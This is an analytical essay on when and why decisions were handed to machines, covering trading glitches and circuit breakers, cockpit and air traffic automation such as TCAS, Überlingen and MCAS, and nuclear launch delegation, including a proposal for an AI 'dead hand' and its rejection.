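On 1 August 2012, people at Knight Capital had 45 minutes to stop a trading fault. The firm was introducing new trading software, but a technician had failed to install it on one of eight servers. That server ran old code, which kept sending orders after customers' orders had already been filled. Knight made about 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 orders, and lost more than $460 million.

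Knight Capital's systems had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that worked, which spread the fault to those servers too. They could have stopped the losses within seconds if they had known what to switch off. Norbert Wiener's warning that people may understand a machine too late explains this failure better than slow reflexes do.

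### How circuit breakers give people time

The Brady report recommended "circuit breakers", rules that halt trading when prices fall too far. A halt would give traders time to assess what was happening, let banks check who could pay, and show potential buyers how many shares were for sale. Recent proposals for waiting periods in AI development are based on similar reasoning.

The first US rules took effect in 1988. The current version, in force since 2013, compares the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with its closing value on the previous trading day.

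| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. to the 4 p.m. close |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

If the index closed at 6,000 on Monday, trading on Tuesday halts when it falls to 5,580 and again at 5,220, and ends for the day at 4,800. Each of the first two halts can happen only once a day. The halts apply to all US shares and related options and futures. Investors can usually enter and cancel orders during a halt, and exchanges then match the waiting orders in an auction to set a new price.

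Separate rules cover individual shares. For most large companies, trades during most of the day must stay within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes. If buyers and sellers can't agree on a price inside that range for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

A market-wide trading halt starts automatically, without an official's approval, and its purpose is to return decisions to people. An official would need time to decide, and the delay would create uncertainty. During the 1987 crash, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, David Ruder, mentioned the possibility of a brief halt, and some traders reportedly sold in case the exchange closed. With a published threshold, everyone knows in advance what will trigger a halt.

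The 7% rule first halted the whole market in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. Trading stopped within about five minutes of the opening on 9 and 12 March, one second after the opening on 16 March, and shortly before 1 p.m. on 18 March. The index ended those days down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2%, and it never reached the second threshold.

### Do circuit breakers calm markets?

Critics fear that a circuit breaker pushes prices toward its threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. If the index is down 6%, an investor who needs cash today may sell at once in case trading halts. Those sales can cause the halt, even if prices would otherwise have steadied. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed how this could happen in a 1994 model, and in later models a circuit breaker can make prices more volatile as they approach the threshold.

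In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. On 7 January, the 5% halt came within 15 minutes of the opening, and the fall reached 7% about two minutes after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days. In New York in October 1997, the Dow similarly fell from the first threshold then in force to the second within about 25 minutes after trading resumed.

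The evidence from March 2020 is more favourable. A working group of US exchanges and other firms judged that the halts had calmed trading, and saw little sign of a magnet effect. But the exchanges run the halts themselves, and four halts in ten days are a small sample. The US thresholds are also much further apart than China's were. After the first halt, at a 7% fall, US investors can expect the market to stay open unless it falls another 6 percentage points, while in China the second halt was only 2 points beyond the first.

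None of these cases shows what would have happened without a halt, since prices tend to fall fast in a panic anyway. The rules for individual shares offer a better test, because smaller companies have a 10% range instead of 5%. Researchers could compare similar companies on either side of the boundary between the two groups and check whether selling speeds up as a price fall nears 5% only for companies with the 5% range.

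### AI agents that trade

In autumn 2025 the start-up Nof1 gave six AI language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency, with no person approving their trades. After about two and a half weeks, two had made money and four had lost money, including two that lost more than half of their $10,000. The contest was too short to distinguish skill from luck.

A language model that takes seconds to answer can't compete with programs that respond in microseconds. It is more useful for decisions made over minutes, hours or days, which people generally have time to make themselves. Someone who lets an AI agent manage their savings is more likely to want to save effort or make better choices than to gain a few seconds.

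US brokers remain responsible for their automated orders. A rule adopted after the 2010 Flash Crash requires them to have controls that block orders above set limits before they reach an exchange. The rule was already in force when Knight's server failed, and regulators fined the firm $12 million because its controls were inadequate.

### Applying the four conditions

Relays and load shedding meet the first condition for creep because people were too slow to do these jobs. Dispatch and day-ahead scheduling meet the second because operators had time to make these decisions and once made them by hand. Ohio Edison's engineers added the dispatch computer to an existing automatic control, which is the kind of traceable link that is missing for weapons.

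But that existing system controlled frequency, which people had managed by hand, so speed was not clearly the reason for automating it. It is also unclear whether the case meets the fourth condition. Travers describes the benefit as economic efficiency, and saving fuel would have been a good reason to buy the computer anyway. The earlier equipment may still have made dispatch cheaper to automate, since the utility already had a way to send signals to its power stations.

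The order of events in markets suggests that automation did not spread from fast decisions to slower ones. Index funds and portfolio insurance came before high-frequency trading, as did investment firms such as Renaissance Technologies, whose computers were choosing trades over days by the late 1980s. A better example of such a spread is the recent move by some high-frequency firms, such as Hudson River Trading, into positions that they hold for days. These firms can reuse their data, software and staff, which connects the slower trading to the faster, but the prospect of higher profits explains the move at least as well.

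Circuit breakers are closer to an example of a limit that lasted. They restrict people as well as machines, exchanges could easily remove them, and they have come under severe pressure. The United States has revised its thresholds several times since 1988 but kept the rule, while China abandoned its own within days.

Utility records from the 1950s and 1960s could settle the question for power grids. Many companies automated dispatch in those years, and trade journals often reported what they bought. If companies that already had automatic frequency control automated dispatch years before others without it, of the same size and with similar fuel costs, then frequency control probably contributed to the automation of dispatch. To show that the speed argument played a part, a researcher would also need to find engineers or managers justifying the purchase of frequency control by saying that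 operators were too slow.

For markets, the most useful evidence would be trading firms' internal rules on which positions need a person's approval. Firms that began with millisecond trading might let programs hold positions for days with less human review than firms that began with slower trading. If the programs at both kinds of firm had similar records of profit and error, a likely explanation would be that the first kind kept a habit they formed when trades were too fast for people to review.

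## Which limits held in cockpits and air traffic control?

Aviation regulators publish their rules on which decisions need a person's approval, which trading firms seldom do. After a crash, investigators often publish a second-by-second account of what the pilots, controllers and computers did. These records make it easier to see why people gave machines authority in flight and which limits on that authority survived.

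### From the first autopilots to emergency landings

The first autopilots took over a slow and tiring job. In 1914 the American inventor Lawrence Sperry flew past a crowd near Paris with his hands in the air while gyroscopes kept the aircraft level. In 1933 Wiley Post flew around the world alone in under eight days, with a Sperry autopilot that let him rest. Pilots have plenty of time to correct a gentle drift, so speed was not the reason for automating the task. Cockpit automation therefore spread in the opposite direction from creep, starting with decisions people had time to make and reaching urgent ones later.

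Speed is a better explanation for the limits in the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988. The pilot's stick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces (fly-by-wire). In normal operation the computers won't let the pilot bank the aircraft beyond 67 degrees, stall it or overload its structure. Suppose a pilot sees a hillside ahead. In an older aircraft, the pilot has a second or two to find the steepest climb the wings can sustain, and may stall by pulling too hard. In the A320, the pilot can pull the stick fully back, and the computers find and hold that climb.

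Boeing gave pilots more authority on its 777, which entered service in 1995, by letting them exceed similar limits if they use more force. Both aircraft have good safety records, so a shortage of time doesn't settle whether the pilot or the computer should have final authority. Absolute limits also carry a risk. In October 2008, bad data from one sensor unit led the computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 to push the nose down twice, and the aircraft didn't respond at first when the captain pulled back. The dives injured more than 100 people.

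The US Air Force began installing automatic ground-collision avoidance in its F-16 fighters in 2014 because a pilot may have too little time to react or may be unable to. A fighter diving at 600 knots and 50 degrees loses about 780 feet a second, so from 8,000 feet it hits the ground in roughly ten seconds. The pilot may be looking elsewhere or may have passed out in a hard turn. The computer compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain, and if a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

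The engineers required the system first to do no harm, then to stay out of the pilot's way, and only then to avoid the ground. It waits until an alert pilot would already have pulled up, and the pilot can override it. The Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots. The design itself restricts automation to cases that speed justifies, because the computer takes over only when a person has almost no time left.

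Some small aircraft have emergency landing systems in case the pilot is incapacitated. A passenger can turn on Garmin's Autoland by pressing a button, and it turns on automatically if the pilot stops responding. It then picks a runway, broadcasts the planned landing by radio, lands and stops the engines. An unconscious pilot can't make a decision no matter how much time is available, so the speed argument applies even with hours of fuel left. King Air Magazine reports that regulators first certified Autoland in 2020 and that more than 1,700 aircraft now have it.

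Garmin Autoland first landed a plane in a real emergency near Denver on 20 December 2025. Two pilots were flying a King Air without passengers when the pilot lost contact with air traffic control, according to an FAA statement quoted in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025). FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports that the cabin had lost pressure at 23,000 feet and that the system had switched itself on. Both pilots were conscious and chose to monitor it because conditions were complex. They had put on oxygen masks, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. The operator praised the pilots' "exceptional judgment" in a statement quoted by Thurber (2025) in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*.

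The first aircraft the system landed had pilots who could still act, although it was meant for pilots who can't. This use goes slightly beyond the original reason for giving the system authority. But the pilots chose to let it land the aircraft and could have switched it off. Low pressure can also impair people's judgement before they notice it, which is a good reason not to interfere with a system that is working.

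### Minutes for controllers, seconds for pilots

Aviation divides the job of preventing collisions by time. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, describes three layers. Planners design routes and limit traffic so that no area is overloaded. Controllers then keep aircraft a set distance apart, with software that can predict conflicts up to about 20 minutes ahead. If both layers fail, pilots avoid the collision themselves with the help of TCAS, an onboard system that commands them to climb or descend.

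TCAS works independently of the controllers. It questions the radio transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how soon they will be closest:

**seconds to closest approach = 3,600 × distance in nautical miles ÷ closing speed in knots.**

It makes a similar calculation for height, and both results must fall below a threshold before it issues an alert. There are also minimum distances for aircraft that approach each other very slowly. The FAA gives these thresholds:

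| Height of the aircraft | Warning about traffic | Command to the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 feet above the ground | 20 seconds | None |
| 1,000 to 2,350 feet above the ground | 25 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 2,350 to 5,000 feet | 30 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 5,000 to 10,000 feet | 40 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 10,000 to 20,000 feet | 45 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Above 20,000 feet | 48 seconds | 35 seconds |

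If two airliners fly towards each other at 480 knots each, their closing speed is 960 knots. At 36,000 feet, the collision avoidance system TCAS warns pilots when the aircraft are 12.8 nautical miles apart and issues a command at 9.3. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate so that they don't send both pilots the same way.

Longer thresholds would give pilots more time but would also cause more false alarms. The FAA and the airlines rejected designs from around 1970 because they would have raised too many alarms near busy airports. Congress made TCAS compulsory for larger airliners only after an airliner and a private aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986. The FAA's safety studies found that TCAS would cause some near-collisions but would cut the total by more than 90%. This finding supports the premise that a machine acting in time does better than a person.

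### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany on crossing paths. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators (BFU), reconstructs the last minute before the aircraft collided.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
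|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews about traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. Each aircraft had descended about 1,110 feet when they collided, so if either had stayed level, the other would probably have passed safely below it. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

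The controller didn't know what instructions TCAS had given the pilots. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 13 seconds before the collision, but he didn't hear them. Speech was also slow for the time available. His first instruction alone took nearly eight seconds, so by then speed was a good reason to rely on TCAS.

But people had had enough time to prevent the emergency. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the conflict about two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich, but the direct lines were out of service. The Zurich controller was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had also removed the visual conflict warning from his screen. Better staffing and a working telephone would probably have let the controllers separate the aircraft without TCAS.

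The rules were unclear about whether pilots should obey TCAS or the controller. ICAO (2002), the UN's aviation agency, pointed out in a letter to governments that its 1997 training guidance already told pilots to follow TCAS if the two conflicted. But the BFU found that the Tupolev's operating manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and that the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. A similar conflict had led to a near-collision over Japan in January 2001. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes how the agency then strengthened its procedures.

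The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* now requires pilots in Britain to follow a TCAS command immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports a command, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path and is no longer responsible for keeping it apart from others affected by the manoeuvre. The controller resumes responsibility after acknowledging that the aircraft is returning to its cleared route or height. The imaginary dam needed a similar rule for returning control of the gates to the engineer after a flash flood.

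### When the autopilot obeys the command

The rule requires pilots to obey TCAS, but they often respond incorrectly. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* cites a 2021 EUROCONTROL study in which crews responded correctly to only 58.7% of commands, and to only 33.7% of "climb" and "descend" commands.

Airbus therefore lets the autopilot fly the manoeuvre on many of its aircraft, while the pilots watch and can take over at any time. Airbus, which sells the function, reports that crews left the autopilot on for 91% of commands in more than 130,000 flights by two of its larger models. SESAR, a European air traffic research programme, discusses extending the function to all aircraft with TCAS in *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, set conditions in *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto ACAS)*, including that pilots must still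 be able to fly the manoeuvre by hand.

This is more automation of the same fast decision, so it doesn't count as creep. Another Airbus function comes closer to creep. Many TCAS commands occur because an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned height and TCAS can't detect that it is about to level off. ICAO advises pilots to reduce their rate of climb or descent beforehand, which they usually have time to do. On newer Airbus aircraft, the autopilot reduces it when TCAS issues a traffic warning, which comes before a command.

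The function uses shared equipment, and pilots had time to make the decision. But it only changes how quickly the aircraft reaches a height that people have already chosen, and the wish to avoid needless alarms explains the function well enough.

### The plan to automate controllers' work

In 1981 the FAA published a plan to modernise American air traffic control, including a project called AERA. At first, AERA's computers would detect conflicts and help controllers plan. Later they would resolve routine conflicts and carry out the solutions themselves, and eventually the system would be fully automated. Such decisions can usually wait for minutes, so the plan would have extended automated authority well beyond the last 35 seconds.

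The stated reasons had little to do with speed. *FAA's Advanced Automation System* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, listed the expected benefits of the wider programme as higher controller productivity, lower operating costs and lower fuel use. President Reagan had dismissed more than 11,000 striking controllers in August 1981, which must have made a system that needed fewer controllers more attractive. According to Li's *Advanced Automation System* (1994), the original design would have merged over 230 control facilities into 23.

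The programme failed before it reached AERA, which was to run on the programme's last component. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Advance Automation System* (1998) reports that the FAA asked for key systems that would be out of service for only about three seconds a year. By 1994 the contractor, IBM, was in effect rewriting every line of the software for the controllers' new workstations. The estimated cost had risen from $4.8 billion to as much as $7 billion. The FAA scaled the workstations back in June 1994 and cancelled the component meant for AERA. The government had spent about $2.6 billion on the programme, and the inspectors estimated that it lost about $1.5 billion of that.

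The inspectors blamed overambitious plans, weak supervision and changing requirements. They didn't report that anyone had decided computers shouldn't separate aircraft. Nelson (2024), an analyst who worked on the programme's costs and benefits, recalls in the memoir *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan* that the programme ended although the analysis favoured it. Controllers therefore kept the job of separating aircraft in 1994 mainly because a software project failed.

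Experts later gave reasons for leaving decisions to controllers. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) recommended tools to help controllers make decisions and extensive automation for gathering and presenting information. Work on AERA continued in programmes such as Initial Conflict Probe, which warns controllers of possible conflicts but leaves the decision to them.

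Pressure to automate has returned. Domogala's *Back To The Future*, written for the international controllers' federation, describes European hopes of using machine learning to relieve crowded airspace. The software would first suggest solutions to controllers and later resolve conflicts by itself, much as the FAA planned more than 40 years ago.

### The flight engineer and the second pilot

Many large airliners used to have a third seat in the cockpit for a flight engineer, who managed the engines, fuel, electricity and hydraulics. By the late 1970s, computers could monitor most of these systems and show pilots only what needed attention. Airlines wanted to save the engineer's salary, but the main American pilots' union argued that the new jets needed three people. In July 1981 a task force appointed by President Reagan concluded that two pilots could fly them safely. Airlines then bought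 the Boeing 767 with a two-person cockpit, and in 1989 a version of the much larger 747 entered service without a flight engineer.

Much of the flight engineer's work was slow, such as balancing fuel between tanks during a long flight. Cost explains the automation of this work better than the need for speed does, and there is no sign that anyone cited an emergency system as a precedent.

Airlines also have a financial reason to remove the second pilot. On long flights they carry extra pilots so that some can rest while two fly. Under a proposal called extended minimum crew operations, one pilot would stay at the controls for long parts of the cruise while the other rested. The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' union body, argues that the purpose is to stretch the limits on working hours, and that the industry's next step would be a single pilot for the whole flight. In 2021 Reuters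 reported that Airbus and Cathay Pacific were working on letting one pilot fly the cruise on long-distance flights.

The European regulator, EASA, commissioned an outside organisation to study both ideas. The resulting *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (2025) carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily EASA's. But EASA agreed with its conclusion that with current cockpits, equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated", as quoted in AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research* (2025). The risks included incapacity, fatigue, drowsiness and having no colleague to check for mistakes, according to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025).

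That headline overstates the finding, which applies only to present technology. EASA wants more research and new equipment before it proceeds. In *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025), AFM.aero expected Airbus to continue its own work. Large airliners still had to carry two pilots in 2026.

### MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the tail, so that the aircraft would handle as certification rules required. Pilots were fast enough to do this themselves, but Boeing mainly wanted to keep the new aircraft similar to the old one so that airlines could avoid expensive simulator training.

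The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down, paused after the pilots corrected it, and then pushed again. In October 2018 this happened more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight before the plane crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

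Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and start to correct it within about four seconds. But a US House committee found in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. The airline pilots were even less likely to recognise the problem, because their manuals didn't explain MCAS. They were on the loop in principle, but they needed more time to understand the system than Boeing had allowed.

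Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide. Before the FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020, Boeing kept MCAS but changed it to compare both sensors, act only once each time they registered a steep angle, and never push harder than a pilot could counter with the control column.

### What kept the limits

The table applies the test for a limit that held to four restrictions on automation in aviation.

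| Restriction | Was it possible to cross? | Pressure to cross it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A controller decides how to keep aircraft apart | Not in 1994, uncertain now | Staff costs, fuel, crowded airspace | Still stands |
| An airliner has two pilots | In part, as some small jets already fly with one | Crew costs | Still stands |
| A large airliner has a flight engineer | Yes, by about 1980 | Crew costs | Fell in the 1980s |
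| A pilot flies the collision-avoidance manoeuvre | Yes | Poor responses by pilots | Fell on many Airbus aircraft |

The requirement for two pilots comes closest to passing the test. Modern airliners can cruise and land automatically, so the obstacle to removing one pilot is coping when the other falls ill or makes a mistake. Air traffic control is a weaker case because no system has been able to safely take over a whole region's traffic.

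Certification seems to have mattered more than union opposition in decisions about both the flight engineer and the second pilot, because anyone who wants a smaller crew has to show that it is safe. American pilots opposed losing the flight engineer, but their union lost in 1981, when a task force found that the smaller crew was safe. IFALPA opposes single-pilot cruise just as strongly, though its members' concern for safety is hard to separate from their interest in keeping jobs. In 2025 the study supported the pilots, and the second pilot stayed.

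Certification works only if regulators learn what the machine can do and how quickly pilots will respond. The FAA left much of the assessment of MCAS to Boeing's employees and didn't fully understand how powerful the final version was. The prospect of legal claims didn't stop Boeing either, though in 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge over the aircraft.

Regulators have not consistently favored people or machines after accident investigations. After Überlingen, they gave TCAS clear priority over controllers, and after the 737 MAX crashes they reduced what MCAS could do. In both cases, investigators could compare, second by second, what the machine had done with what the people knew at the time. Slower decisions, such as the fraud findings in Michigan, can harm people for years before anyone makes a similar comparison.

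The limit on crew size may last only until the technical problem behind it is solved. Part of the European study's objection would be answered if a cockpit could detect a drowsy pilot, wake the one who is resting and land by itself if neither responded. Airlines could then rely on that system, justified as protection against pilot incapacity, to leave one pilot in charge for hours of cruise, when most decisions can wait. They would do so to cut crew costs, as they did when they removed the flight engineer, but the emergency system would have made the change possible.

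## Why the decision to launch nuclear weapons has stayed with people

An American president warned of incoming missiles might have six minutes to decide whether to launch US missiles before the attack destroyed them. New York's grid operator had at least seven minutes in 1965 and still failed to decide. The speed argument for automation therefore seems to apply to nuclear launch about as well as to load shedding, but governments have left the launch decision to people.

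### From detection to impact

Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand*, the republished text of a 2019 article by the nuclear strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, gives these flight times to the United States:

| Weapon | Time from launch to impact |
|---|---|
| Soviet bomber in the 1950s | Hours |
| Land-based ballistic missile | About 30 minutes |
| Ballistic missile from a submarine | About 15 minutes |
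| Hypersonic cruise missile | Perhaps 6 minutes |

The president gets only part of that time:

**time to decide = flight time − time to confirm the attack − time to brief the president − time to send the order and launch.**

Suppose it takes 8 minutes to confirm the attack, 4 to reach and brief the president, and 12 to send the order and launch the missiles in response. If the attack comes from land-based missiles, the president then has 6 minutes to decide, which is also the most that Lowther and McGiffin think a president may have. A missile from a submarine would land 9 minutes before the response could be launched, even if the president decided instantly.

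The deadline exists because some American missiles are in silos whose locations Russia knows. Firing them before the incoming warheads land is called launch on warning. It became part of the US nuclear war plan under Presidents Carter and Reagan, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified documents. The Archive notes that the decision is irreversible because a ballistic missile can't be recalled after launch.

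A president who misses the six-minute deadline may lose the missiles in silos, but those on submarines at sea would survive. The deadline therefore applies only to deciding whether to fire the silo missiles before they are lost. The president could take hours or days to decide whether to retaliate at all.

### What people did in 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens in US command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack, because data from an exercise had got into the live warning computers. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him on board. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes.

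On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip corrupted the count of incoming missiles that a computer was sending to the command centres. Screens showed 2 missiles, then 200, and bomber crews started their engines. But the displays in different centres did not match, and officers again found that the sensors had detected nothing. The fault came back three days later.

The third alarm came on 26 September 1983, when the Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight on clouds for rocket exhaust. Petrov later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with five missiles, and that ground radar had detected nothing. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, doubts that anyone can be sure an artificial intelligence would have reached the same decision. Petrov had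 no authority to launch, however, and his superiors might also have rejected the warning.

An automatic system that relied on the screens or the satellites alone would have launched missiles in all three cases. Probably nobody would build it that way, and a rule requiring confirmation by radar would probably have prevented all three mistakes. But radar detects a missile later than satellites do, so the rule would use up some of the minutes that automation was meant to save. It would also protect only against the kinds of error its designers had thought of, and few people would have thought of an exercise tape.

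Sensors also pick up many harmless events. According to a Senate report that a lawyer quoted at a 1985 court hearing, officers held 3,703 routine conferences to assess such readings between January 1979 and June 1980, or nearly seven a day. The hearing transcript is in the Ninth Circuit's *Clifford Johnson, Plaintiff-Appellant v. Caspar Weinberger, Defendant-Appellee* (1985). If an automatic system wrongly launched nuclear weapons in response to one in a million of these readings, the chance of an accidental nuclear war within 40 years would be about 9%. This figure is rough, since most of the readings probably looked nothing like an attack.

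### Eisenhower's advance authorisations

When American presidents gave up some of their authority for the sake of speed, they gave it to military commanders. The National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) traces the first step to a panel of scientists under James Killian, the president of MIT. In February 1955 the panel recommended arming air defences with nuclear warheads and giving the military "advance authority" to use them instantly. It argued that there would be too little time to get the president's permission after radar detected Soviet bombers. President Eisenhower signed the authorisation in April 1956.

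In May 1957 Eisenhower approved guidelines for a broader advance authorization to use nuclear weapons. According to Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, the resulting instructions covered the commanders of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic, of the nuclear bombers and missiles, and a few others. They could use nuclear weapons if they came under major attack and could not reach the president in time. The attack did not have to be nuclear. If Soviet-led forces had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks, the commander in Europe could have responded with nuclear weapons.

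In 1958 Eisenhower objected that extending launch authority to a local commander would be "getting pretty far out", though he accepted that a fast response might require more delegation. He worried about the wording and revised drafts of the permission until 1960 to prevent anyone from assuming the authority by accident. The final permission lasted only until the commander could reach the president or a successor.

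This is the clearest case so far of authority spreading from a decision that was too fast for the usual procedure, although it passed to other people rather than to machines. It meets the first condition for creep, because the Killian panel gave speed as its reason. It also meets the third, because the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* again cites "urgency of time" and refers to the air defence authorisation, which it leaves unchanged.

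The second condition is more doubtful. A ground invasion takes hours or days, which is longer than an air raid, but the instructions covered only cases in which commanders could not wait. Some of the instructions dealt with broken communications rather than speed. Part of the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, for example, applies after a nuclear attack "has in fact occurred" and the commander can't reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The fourth condition faces a strong rival explanation. NATO's war plans already called for using nuclear weapons early, so Eisenhower would have had reason to delegate their use in Europe even if he had never armed an air defence rocket.

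### Locks, codes and the orders of 1968

Later presidents took some of this authority back. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists a White House memorandum of June 1962 on "permissive links" for nuclear weapons in NATO, and a 1963 paper on them for the Minuteman missile. A permissive link is a lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone enters a code. It stops soldiers or thieves from using the weapon on their own, but a commander who has both the codes and delegated authority can still use it.

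The delegation survived under the code name Furtherance. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) reports that by 1968 the orders required commanders to launch a nearly automatic full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. This applied whichever of the two had attacked, and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. Like the relay setting that blacked out New York, the orders authorised action in advance under a rule that no longer suited the conditions.

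On 14 October 1968, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended changing the standing orders for responding to an attack. Under the new orders, a nuclear response could be limited and could target either the Soviet Union or China, and the response to a conventional attack would be conventional (National Security Archive, 1968). Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, told Johnson that the old orders were "dangerous", and Johnson approved the new ones the next day.

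The authority to use nuclear air defence weapons, the original exception, was still in effect in 1968. It lost its purpose only when the United States retired the last of those weapons in 1986. When Burr wrote in 2012, it was still secret whether any other delegation survived.

### The officers in Perimeter

The Soviet Union came closest to automating retaliation. In the 1980s it introduced Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, to ensure it could strike back even if an attack killed its leaders. According to Field, the system looked for signs of a nuclear explosion and for the loss of the military command. If it found both, three officers in a deep bunker were to launch small rockets that would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles.

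Accounts differ on how much the officers had to decide. War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, describes Perimeter as automatically passing the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official. Lowther and McGiffin cite the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* for the view that Perimeter became "ultrafast and automated" after the leaders gave an order. Hoffman also reports that Soviet planners considered and rejected a version with no people in it. A former commander of Russia's missile forces has said that Perimeter still works and that Russia has improved it.

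In all of these accounts, machines determined when the officers received their authority to launch, and the officers would have had little information of their own to question that authority. But Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who is sure that retaliation will follow an attack has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning, and can wait to see whether any weapons explode.

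### Clifford Johnson's lawsuits

Clifford Johnson, a computer professional from London, sued US Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger in February 1984, after the United States deployed cruise missiles in Britain. He asked the US courts to rule that launch on warning already left the decision to machines. Neumann (1985) reproduces his complaint in *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems*. Johnson argued that the response time was too short for the president to exercise any competent judgement. He concluded that launch on warning was "essentially autonomous" and unconstitutionally took away both Congress's power to declare war and the president's power to command.

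Johnson accepted the speed argument's premise that people are too slow but concluded, as Wiener had, that the country should not be ready to act on a warning that nobody has time to judge.

A district court dismissed the case as a political question. At the appeal hearing in July 1985, one judge summed up the theory as a decision to strike "turned over to a computer". The government's lawyer, John Penrose, suggested that a nuclear launch might count as military action of limited duration, but he declined to defend the policy on its merits. He said the issue was whether courts should rule on launch on warning at all, not whether it was the dumbest idea in more than a century.

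Penrose also argued for speed. He imagined a submarine near Washington whose missile would land in three minutes or, a year later, in 90 seconds, and argued that the constitution could not forbid the government to prepare for such an attack. But his example also counts against relying on the president's judgement, since nobody could brief a president in 90 seconds.

Johnson lost a second suit in 1988. In *Clifford J. Johnson, Plaintiff-appellant, v. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger, Defendant-appellee*, Beezer (1988) wrote for the appeals court that Johnson had no standing to sue because the injury he feared was hypothetical and everyone else shared it. The court left such complaints to Congress and the president, and did not decide whether a launch within minutes of a computer's warning is a human decision.

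### A proposal to automate the response

In August 2019, Lowther and McGiffin argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and AI were leaving presidents too little time to decide how to respond to an attack. They listed four possible solutions. The United States could build forces able to survive a first strike, attack first when it had evidence that an enemy was preparing to strike, or station missiles near its rivals to push them into negotiations. Or it could develop an AI system with "predetermined response decisions". The president would choose the responses in advance, and the system would detect an attack, pick the matching response and order it.

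"America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" proposes a system that would go further than Perimeter by judging the incoming attack itself. The article concedes that AI can't learn nuclear war by repetition, as it learns the board game Go, and that AI has failed many times. It also concedes that the country's choice of option matters less than the shrinking time to respond to an attack.

Within weeks, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, rejected the claim that America needs a dead hand, replying "No. We do not" (Breaking Defense, 2019).

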